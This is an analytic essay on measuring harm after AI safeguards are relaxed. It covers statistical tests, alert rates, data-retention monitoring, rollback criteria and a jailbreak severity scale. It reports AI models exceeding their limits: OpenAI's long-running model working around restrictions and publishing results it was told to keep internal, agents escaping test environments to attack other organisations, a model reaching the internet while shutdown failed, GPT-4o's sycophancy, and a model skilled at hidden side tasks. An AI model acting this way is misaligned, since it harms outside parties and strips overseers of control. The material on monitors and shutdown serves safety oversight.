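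After 30,000 conversations without a severe event, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000. In a product with ten million conversations a day, that rate would mean 1,000 severe events daily. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million conversations without a severe event.

The calculation assumes that the company would have noticed any severe event. If its reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n, or one in 5,000 after 30,000 conversations. The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble those already counted, which may not be true if the earlier ones came from a pilot with vetted users.

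Showing that a rare harm has become more common takes even more data. Suppose severe events used to occur once per 100,000 conversations and the company wants to detect a doubling. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. If it knows the old rate precisely, the usual approximation is

n = (1.645 × √p₀ + 0.84 × √p₁)² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the doubled rate, and 1.645 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 800,000 conversations.

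With that many conversations, the company should expect 8 severe events at the old rate and 16 at the doubled rate, but the actual counts vary by chance, so the two ranges overlap. Because events come in whole numbers, no threshold gives exactly a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Raising the alarm at 13 events gives a false-alarm risk of about 6% and detects a doubling 81% of the time. Waiting for 14 lowers these to 3% and 73%.

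If the company has to estimate the old rate from a concurrent control group, it needs about 1.9 million conversations in each group. A popular chatbot handles that many quickly, but a verified-access programme with 5,000 users who each have ten conversations a day would need about 74 days to fill both groups, and might be using a new model by then.

Companies can get faster results by also counting milder, more frequent problems. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 problems per 1,000 conversations takes only about 8,000 conversations. But mild problems may not rise and fall with severe ones. A relaxed filter might let through far more rude jokes but no more bomb-making instructions.

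### Most alerts are false when harm is rare

Companies can't have people read every conversation, so they rely on automated monitors to raise alerts. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

share real = (harmful share × detection rate) / (harmful share × detection rate + harmless share × false-alarm rate)

Imagine a monitor that detects 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, in a product where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million conversations:

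| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts are real, or about 1%. People would need about 337 hours to check them all at two minutes each. Banning every flagged user would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one.

The number of alerts is also a poor measure of harm. If the number of harmful conversations doubles to 200, total alerts rise from 10,098 to 10,196, which is less than 1% and easy to mistake for noise. If the company cut its false-alarm rate to 0.05%, it would get about 600 alerts, and the same doubling would raise the total by about a sixth.

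Real filters can flag much more than this. At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's filters flagged less than 5% of sessions. If they flagged 4% and one session in 10,000 was harmful, at most one flagged session in 400 was harmful. Anthropic never meant a flag as an accusation, and at rates like these it shouldn't treat one as proof of misuse.

Finding what the monitor misses is even harder. If reviewers read 10,000 random conversations that triggered no alert and find nothing wrong, the monitor could still be missing up to 300 harmful conversations per million by the 3/n rule, three times the total in the example. Reviewers will find more by reading conversations that almost triggered an alert. A company can also submit harmful test requests and count how many the monitor flags, although these will resemble the misuse the company already knows about.

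### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A company's staff will check the results every day, because it would be foolish to wait for all 800,000 conversations if the first 100,000 already looked terrible. But daily checks invalidate the 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test, which applies only when someone runs the test once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance.

If the company tests each day's conversations separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it tests the growing total each day, the risk grows more slowly because each total includes the earlier data, but it keeps growing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who continually checks such a test is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Lindon and colleagues found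 that Netflix developers reran tests designed for a single use because they wanted to catch faults early.

False alarms reduce safety as well as inconveniencing staff, because people who have investigated five of them may respond more slowly to the sixth alarm.

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test that people can check after every observation. A running score compares how well the data fit the old rate of harm and a higher one, and the test stops when the score crosses one of two boundaries.

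### A sequential test, step by step

Before relaxing the safeguard, the company picks two rates of severe events to compare. We again use the old rate of 1 per 100,000 conversations and twice that rate, 2 per 100,000. The score starts at 1.

A severe event is twice as likely at the doubled rate, so each one doubles the score. A clean conversation is slightly less likely at the doubled rate, so each one multiplies the score by 0.99998/0.99999. One clean conversation makes almost no difference, but 100,000 of them reduce the score to about 37% of what it was.

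The company also sets the boundaries in advance. It will conclude that harm has risen if the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% false-alarm risk it accepts. It will conclude that harm hasn't doubled if the score falls to 0.2, which limits the chance of missing a real doubling to 20%.

Suppose the product has 100,000 conversations a week and the company checks the score every Friday:

| Week | Severe events that week | Calculation | Score |
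|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 × 2² × 0.368 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 × 2³ × 0.368 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.3 × 2 × 0.368 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 × 2⁴ × 0.368 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 18.8 × 2² × 0.368 | 27.6 |

In week 5 the score passes 20 and the company raises the alarm, after 500,000 conversations instead of 800,000. If it had updated the score after every conversation, it would probably have stopped during week 4, with the same limit on false alarms. If there had been no severe events, the score would have fallen to 0.2 after about 161,000 conversations.

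The limit holds because, if the rate hasn't changed, the score behaves like the money of a gambler playing fair games. The occasional doublings balance the tiny losses, so the score stays at 1 on average. A gambler who starts with $1, never borrows and plays only fair games has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play and however often they check their money.

This test, checked after every conversation, takes about 600,000 conversations on average if the rate has doubled and a little under 500,000 if it hasn't changed. An unlucky run can take more than 800,000.

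The example again assumes that the company knows the old rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests that avoid this assumption by comparing counts of events in randomly assigned groups. In a simple version with two equal groups, each severe event is equally likely to come from either group if the relaxation has no effect. If the relaxation doubles harm, each event has a two-thirds chance of coming from the relaxed group. Each event in the relaxed group multiplies the score by 4/3, and each event in the control group multiplies it by 2/3. Suppose the relaxed group had the 12 events in the table and the control group had 5, exactly what the old rate predicts. The score would be only 4.2, far from an alarm, because the test doesn't treat the old rate as known.

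Wald's test also depends on the size of the increase the company chose to look for. If the true rate rises by 30%, the score in the example tends to drift down, and the company will probably conclude, correctly, that harm hasn't doubled, but miss that it has risen.

Newer "anytime-valid" methods also protect against the errors that repeated checking causes, and are more flexible. Some adapt the higher rate to the data as it comes in. Lindon and colleagues' method gives ranges of plausible values that stay valid at every check, covers the whole distribution instead of the average, and can end a test when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, but they were looking for groups of questions on which a model often fails, and 20 conversations are too few for any method to detect a one-in-100,000 event.

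A company that tracks six measures has six chances of a false alarm. Dividing a 5% false-alarm rate equally among them raises the upper boundary for each from 20 to 120, so each alarm takes longer to trigger. It may be better to run the strict test on the one or two most serious harms and treat changes in the other measures as reasons to look more closely.

### What companies disclose about harm in use

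Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mainly covers tests that the company or its partners ran before release. One of the few figures from actual use is that Mythos 5.1 got around its limits in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Without the number of monitored outputs, readers can't work out how many incidents there were. If there were 100 million outputs, for example, there could have been nearly 10,000 incidents.

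The figure also covers only what the monitoring caught. In the same document, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outside partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

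Figures on how often filters trigger show users only how often to expect an interruption. A company could make each relaxation much easier to judge by publishing the rate of confirmed harmful answers before and after it, along with the number of conversations the company checked.

### Monitoring and privacy

Somebody has to read an answer to confirm that it was harmful, but many businesses don't want an AI company keeping their conversations. Some have zero data retention agreements, under which the company doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under these agreements. It can therefore count a customer's alerts but can't check the conversations afterward to see which alerts were correct.

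Checking requests one at a time also misses misuse made up of many ordinary-looking steps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company needs to compare many requests to detect espionage, extortion campaigns and repeated attempts to get past a safeguard. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open some of them, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

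Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it could safely serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large banks. The system entered public beta in November.

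Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets a customer store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. They send any alert to the customer as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for its staff to investigate. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar, but it also sends OpenAI a limited signal that the company can use to decide whether to act against an account.

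| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Looks for patterns across requests | Who can read a flagged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
| Zero data retention with request-by-request checks | The customer, if it keeps a copy | No | The customer's staff, if a copy exists |
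| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys only the customer has | Yes | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under this arrangement the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for people to review, because US law requires it to report them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that, until OpenAI published a promised technical paper, outsiders couldn't check whether the system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading them.

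Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should be better than request-by-request checks at catching an attack in progress. It is less useful for measuring the effect of a relaxation, because only the customer learns which alerts were real. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts. If 1% of alerts are real, as in the Bayes example, a bank's security team will review about 100 alerts for each real one, and may stop reviewing them carefully. Anthropic doesn't use the conversations to train its classifiers, so a mistake one bank finds won't automatically improve the filter for anyone else.

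Customers could fill much of this gap without sharing any private text. Each month they could tell Anthropic how many alerts they had confirmed, dismissed and not yet reviewed. Anthropic could then compare the confirmation rate before and after relaxing a safeguard.

Anthropic has temporarily loosened the retention rule itself. Eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready for them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the real-time classifiers stay on and the company can withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. Limiting it to internal applications lowers the risk. But Anthropic argued in June that some misuse shows up only across many stored requests, and for now it has given up that method of detection for these customers.

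### Harms that logs miss

Even complete logs leave out some of the harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night may gradually stop seeing friends, even though a grader would find the answers in each conversation kind and sensible. The grader would score each conversation as harmless, so the harmful-answer rate wouldn't rise.

To find effects like this, a company has to follow people instead of conversations. It could survey consenting users before the change and again six months later, with some moved to the new rules and others kept on the old ones. Because loneliness is common, the samples can be far smaller than for rare disasters. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share of users who feel severely isolated requires about 12,000 people in each group. The people worst affected may be the least likely to answer the second survey, so the company should also compare the groups' dropout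 rates.

Other harm happens after the user stops using the product. Someone can get an exploit from a model in March and use it in June, and the victim will see a broken network but no sign of which model helped. A hospital that treats an overdose may never ask about chatbots. Companies can collect reports from security firms, poison centres and the police, but these arrive late, and their number depends on publicity. After a newspaper story about one death, doctors may begin asking every patient about AI, which would increase reported cases even if the true number hadn't risen.

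Misuse spread over many accounts can appear in the logs without anyone recognising it. If a group uses 200 accounts to ask five innocent-looking questions each, a reviewer who examines any one account finds nothing wrong. The company has to link the accounts, perhaps through shared payment details or similar timing, and then count them as one operation. Stolen accounts are harder to link because each has a real owner with a normal history.

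Retention limits also make harm harder to measure. If an attacker waits five weeks between steps, Anthropic will have deleted the earlier conversations unless they were flagged. An attacker can also divide the work between Claude and ChatGPT, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's logs contain the whole plan.

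## When and how to reverse a relaxation

Once a company has relaxed a safeguard, the staff who worked on the change want to keep it and users start to depend on it. The company should therefore decide before launch what would make it reverse the change.

### What a rollback criterion needs

A promise to watch closely and act on problems gives nobody a reason to act on any particular day. A usable rollback criterion has five parts. For the chatbot that has begun to discuss doses of sleeping pills, they might be:

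| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Answers that two pharmacists agree endorse a dangerous dose | Staff argue about whether the problem is real |
| Threshold | Three such answers | Each new case looks like too few to act on |
| Time window | Any seven days | Over a long enough period, the total passes three by chance |
| Decision-maker | The safety lead on call, or a named deputy | Everyone waits for someone else |
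| Tested way back | The old version, which still serves some users, and a switch that staff tried last month | Engineers spend weeks rebuilding the old version |

The threshold for reversing a relaxation should depend on how bad the harm is. If the model gives serious help with a pathogen, one confirmed case should be enough for the company to restore the old block. For a milder harm that already occurs at a known rate, the company can use the upper boundary of a sequential test as the threshold, which staff can check every day without adding false alarms.

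A rollback plan can also stop working over time. Six months after the change, the old filter may not work with the current model or may miss new kinds of misuse. Keeping a control group on the old rules partly solves this, because the old version stays in daily use, but the company still has to check that the old version can handle all users at once.

### How much harm occurs before a rollback

A simple formula gives the approximate harm that a bad change does before the company reverses it:

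harm before reversal ≈ daily exposure × excess harm rate × days to detect, decide and restore

If a change causes one extra harmful case per 100,000 conversations, full rollout on a product with 10 million conversations a day would produce 100 extra cases a day, or 500 in total if the company needs five days to switch back. If only 1% of conversations had the change, the same five days would produce 5 extra cases.

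This comparison assumes that detection takes equally long in both rollouts, which is realistic if the warning comes from a weekly review. But a company that has to count cases will notice a problem more slowly in a small rollout. Suppose staff recognise the problem after five harmful cases and then need two days to decide and restore the safeguard. At full rollout, the five cases occur in little more than an hour, and another 200 follow during the two days. At 1%, the five cases take five days, and only two more follow. The totals are 205 and 7, and the difference comes entirely from cases that occur after detection.

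A slow decision therefore does much more harm at full rollout. Each extra day of delay leads to one harmful case at 1% rollout and 100 at full rollout, so a company that skips staging needs a much faster way to decide.

The formula weights all cases equally and counts only those that begin before the rollback. Someone who obtained an exploit on the second day can still use it months later.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

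On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and didn't intend to relax a safeguard. But the new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The effect resembled that of a relaxed safeguard, because a sycophantic model is less likely to tell someone that a plan is dangerous.

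OpenAI had some warning before launch. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it on the basis of these results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

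OpenAI had staged the change, in a sense, but the trial was badly suited to finding this fault. It relied partly on whether users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and OpenAI had added the same kind of feedback as a reward in training. If the training taught the model to win approval at the expense of good advice, a test that measured approval would make the model look better.

OpenAI watched early use of its GPT-4o update for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post from Sam Altman saying that all free users had the old version back but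 paying users were still waiting.

About five days passed from the start of the rollout to the end of the rollback, with roughly three spent on detection and one on restoration. Neowin put the number of active users at 500 million. If a tenth of them used the updated model each day, and it led one in 100,000 of those users to make a harmful decision, there were about 2,500 cases over the five days. Both fractions are guesses, and OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of people harmed.

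Changing the instructions first was a good decision because a stopgap that takes hours lowers the harm rate while the slower rollback proceeds. Restoring the whole previous version also made sense. OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem, so removing only one might not have been enough.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback. These measures should make a bad launch less likely, but OpenAI didn't announce a threshold for reversing one.

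### Fable 5 in June 2026

The US government decided to stop Fable 5. It responded to Amazon researchers' report of a minor bypass with the export controls of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

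Fable 5 had never had a stricter safeguard to restore, so Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were also that strong, removing the model from every user for 19 days looks excessive.

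Officials didn't have those results on 12 June. They had a report that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a very capable new model, and a short suspension while experts investigated was defensible. The first question was whether other public models could do what this one did after the bypass, which testers can often check in a few days by giving them the same task. A criterion fixed in advance could have set a deadline for this check and required access to be restored if the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from those other models.

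A narrower remedy might also have worked. Anthropic was already passing most biology requests to Opus 4.8, and it could have done the same with cybersecurity requests until the new classifier was ready. Programmers would have lost some help with security, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. This wouldn't have satisfied the government's order, though, because the order restricted foreign nationals rather than particular tasks.

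Anthropic later committed to giving officials earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, and to quickly telling them about significant bypasses. It also pointed out that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

### OpenAI's long-running model

A company may have to reverse a relaxation of an agent's limits even if only its own staff use the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of staff and monitored what it did.

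The signal was a series of unauthorised actions. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. In one case it published its results on a public site, although it had been told to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. It wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because forgetting them had caused some of the trouble. The old controls had examined one action at a time, so a series of acceptable steps could lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether the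 model may continue.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the July account, and OpenAI hadn't seen any serious circumvention since.

This is close to how a reversal should work, because OpenAI stopped the model, repaired it, tested the repair and brought it back only to a small group. But the test was fairly weak. OpenAI replayed incidents it already knew about, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing twice. The monitor also relies on the judgment of the user who set the task, and that user may be impatient to see it finished.

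### The pauses of July and September 2026

OpenAI soon had a more serious problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on 20 July the company discovered that agents had escaped from one of its test environments and were attacking another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped them and paused AI training for two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk.

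Under OpenAI's new rules, the system automatically halts a process flagged by a monitor unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in an environment that should have been offline reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. 罗 (2026) reports in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that staff were confused about whether to stop the run and that one of OpenAI's monitoring systems hadn't covered that environment.

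OpenAI had a measure, a time limit and a rule that favoured stopping, but it had no working shutdown and apparently no one who knew that the decision was theirs. A company can find both faults in a drill by raising a false alarm on a harmless job and timing how long it takes to stop.

OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break the system. It also decided not to continue training the model involved, and planned a new run with better alignment. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

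The September pause had conditions for ending it, which is better than setting a fixed length. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the first pause that a lab should get enough time to meet a safety standard. Two weeks may be too long for a simple fault and far too short for a difficult one. But conditions help only if they are demanding, and OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them.

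### A halt in 35 seconds

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI says the system connects all its research work that runs models and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, OpenAI's Control Room marks it as stopped. The job needs permission each time it asks the model for more output, so this blocks its further requests. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that the block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because temporarily stored permissions have to expire first, and that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

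In the September incident, about 168 minutes passed between the start of the problem and the manual stop, counting the full 15 minutes for detection. If the monitor had stopped the job through a working Control Room, the total would have been under 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection. A faster switch would barely shorten that time, so OpenAI should now work on noticing problems sooner.

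The 35 seconds also start only when a person or an automated system triggers the intervention. If the monitor only sends an alert and staff discuss it for two hours, the delay is two hours and 35 seconds.

Control Room doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could reverse a relaxation in ChatGPT, because it covers research and OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down public services. In April 2025, restoring GPT-4o took a day.

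日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes OpenAI's safeguards in three stages, for research, use by staff and release. Training takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also added a required review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes written evidence of safety before any training run of this kind continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

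A safety case could also help with rollbacks, because writing one requires the company to state what it is relying on. If the argument for a relaxation depends on a monitor catching 95% of bad answers, and a later test shows that it catches only 70%, the company has a reason to reverse the relaxation even if it hasn't found anyone who was harmed.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) can be dangerous before anyone has used it to do harm, so counting harmful cases is a poor way to decide how to respond. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging jailbreaks in cybersecurity, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (no real concern) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious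 as the last.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
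| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialists months, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the company has no quick way to block it, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

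Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to illustrate the role of capability gain. In December 2021, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been serious, assuming that no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would score zero.

Measuring severity against existing tools fits the threshold rule, in which C_miss shrinks as attackers gain other options. If a free scanner finds the same flaw, withdrawing the model delays an attacker by a few minutes, while honest users lose everything else the model does. The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably have been rated CJS-0, since weaker models could do the same.

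The comparison can fail when several companies use it at once. If three companies' models all have a jailbreak that reveals the same dangerous technique, each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what the other two allow. All three then score zero, and attackers can still get the technique. To avoid this, the companies would have to assess the shared weakness together and fix it at the same time.

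Adding the scores can also mislead. A jailbreak with the top score of 4 for capability gain and zero on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each. The first could be far more dangerous in the hands of the one group that has it. Assessors can raise its level, but the result then depends on their judgment in the cases where people are most likely to disagree. Discoverability can change suddenly, so assessors have to rescore a confidential jailbreak if it leaks.

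The draft is incomplete as a trigger for reversal. Companies could use its levels as thresholds, but it doesn't set a response to each level, a deadline or a decision-maker. Anthropic has said that it will begin deploying preliminary protections immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, and a good trigger would prompt a reversal before then. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for reports day and night.

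A company could add the missing parts fairly easily. At CJS-3, for example, the on-call safety lead might have 24 hours to route the affected kind of request to a weaker model. At CJS-4, the lead might have to suspend the affected capability within an hour. Publishing these deadlines before the next jailbreak appears, while nobody knows whose model it will affect, matters more than the exact numbers.

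The companies that drafted the scale also sell or host AI models, and a low score spares them an expensive suspension. Outside assessors should therefore check at least the judgment about capability gain, because a zero there ends the process. The scale covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to judge GPT-4o's flattery, or the long-running model, which nobody had jailbroken.

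### Automatic and discretionary triggers

A company can restore the old safeguard automatically as soon as a measure crosses its threshold, or leave the decision to a person. Neither method would have been enough on its own in all the cases above. Before the GPT-4o update, the numbers looked good, and only the testers' impressions suggested a problem. In September 2026, staff knew about the alert within 18 minutes but let the run continue for hours, so a working automatic stop would have ended it sooner.

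Automatic triggers suit harms that the company can count reliably. They aren't affected by fatigue, and they spare staff from having to justify the removal of a popular feature to a manager. But they should depend on confirmed cases or a statistical test instead of raw alerts. If only 1% of alerts are real, a system that reversed the change at every alert would repeatedly switch the safeguard on and off because of false alarms. If a trigger counts user complaints, a few hundred people who dislike a change could undo it by filing false complaints.

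OpenAI's 30-minute rule combines the two approaches. Staff can keep a process running only by establishing that the alarm is false, so it stops if they are unsure or absent. The rule works only if there are few enough alarms to investigate. Two reviewers who each need ten minutes per alarm can check six in half an hour. If a seventh arrives, they have to let a harmless job stop or approve one without checking it properly.

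Monitoring at this level uses about 20% of computing power, according to The Next Web. For a company that has trained a model to work alone for days, that may still be a smaller loss than another attack on someone else's network.

Stopping by default is easier to justify in research, where a false alarm delays an experiment. If ChatGPT stopped answering whenever its monitoring failed, a small fault could cut off hundreds of millions of people. A better default for a relaxed safeguard is to return to the old one. The company could let the looser setting expire every week unless the decision-maker renews it. A missed renewal would then bring back some unnecessary refusals, but everything else would continue to work.

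People should also be free to reverse a change when no threshold has been met, because thresholds cover only the harms that someone thought of in advance. Letting staff keep a change after a threshold has been met is more dangerous, because if they can ignore a threshold whenever they find a reason, it no longer constrains them. A company could allow exceptions but require the decision-maker to sign a written explanation, which a board committee reads within a week.

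### Who should have the power to reverse

Product teams should be able to reverse a relaxation at any time, because they know the system best and can usually act fastest. But they shouldn't be the only people who can, because they also tend to know best how much a change has increased use, and their bonuses or reputations may depend on that increase.

Safety staff have less reason to defend a change, though at OpenAI they don't make the final decision on which safeguards a release requires. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

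That arrangement is reasonable for a launch, which can wait a week, but too slow for a rollback. In the example with 100 harmful cases a day, taking two days to find an executive to approve the rollback would allow 200 more. A safety lead should be able to restore the old safeguard without approval for a limited time, perhaps 72 hours, after which senior leadership has to decide whether to keep it. If the lead is wrong, users face the old refusals for three days.

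Relaxing the safeguard again should take longer and need more people's agreement than it did the first time, because the company knows that its first judgment was mistaken and has to show that the repair works. OpenAI did this to some extent with its long-running model, which it returned only to limited use after new tests.

The power to reverse a relaxation also has to belong to a post that someone currently holds. The Next Web, citing Axios, described several departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including senior alignment staff. A reversal criterion that names one person and no deputy will fail once that person leaves.

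Companies can be too confident that they won't need to reverse a relaxation. Axios reported Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But TechSpot noted in September that Anthropic had admitted its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into three organisations. Anthropic needs a tested way to stop even if its safeguards are better than OpenAI's.

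Governments don't earn money from a relaxation, and they can act when a company refuses to. They may also know about threats that a company can't see. But they rarely have access to the logs needed to measure how much harm a change is doing, and their legal powers may not fit the problem. For example, when the US government used export controls in response to a bypass of a security filter, all users lost access to the model, including lawyers and schoolteachers.

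Governments are better placed to be a last resort. They could require companies to publish rollback criteria, have independent experts test whether the rollback works, and order a reversal when a company ignores its own threshold. In the rare case that a jailbreak could contribute to mass casualties, officials should be able to order a halt before examining the evidence. They should specify what the order covers, when it expires and what result would end it sooner. Fable 5's users had no public standard of that kind in June 2026.

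## What cannot be undone

A rollback restores a safeguard, but it may not undo the effects of having relaxed it. Someone who obtained a working exploit under a looser filter still has it after the company restores the stricter filter. Before relaxing a safeguard, a company should therefore ask how much of the resulting harm a rollback would stop.

### From a filter to a death

The table lists six things a relaxation can change, from the easiest to reverse to the hardest:

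| What changed | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A filter on the company's own servers | Switch the old filter back on | Whatever got through in the meantime |
| Users' expectations | Give notice and offer a substitute | Anger, cancelled subscriptions and pressure to relax again |
| A signed contract | Renegotiate, pay damages or wait for it to expire | The customer's rights until then |
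| Information a user received | Ban the user and warn likely victims | The user's copy |
| Published weights | Stop distributing them | Every downloaded copy, and whatever people do with it |
| A death | Nothing | The death |

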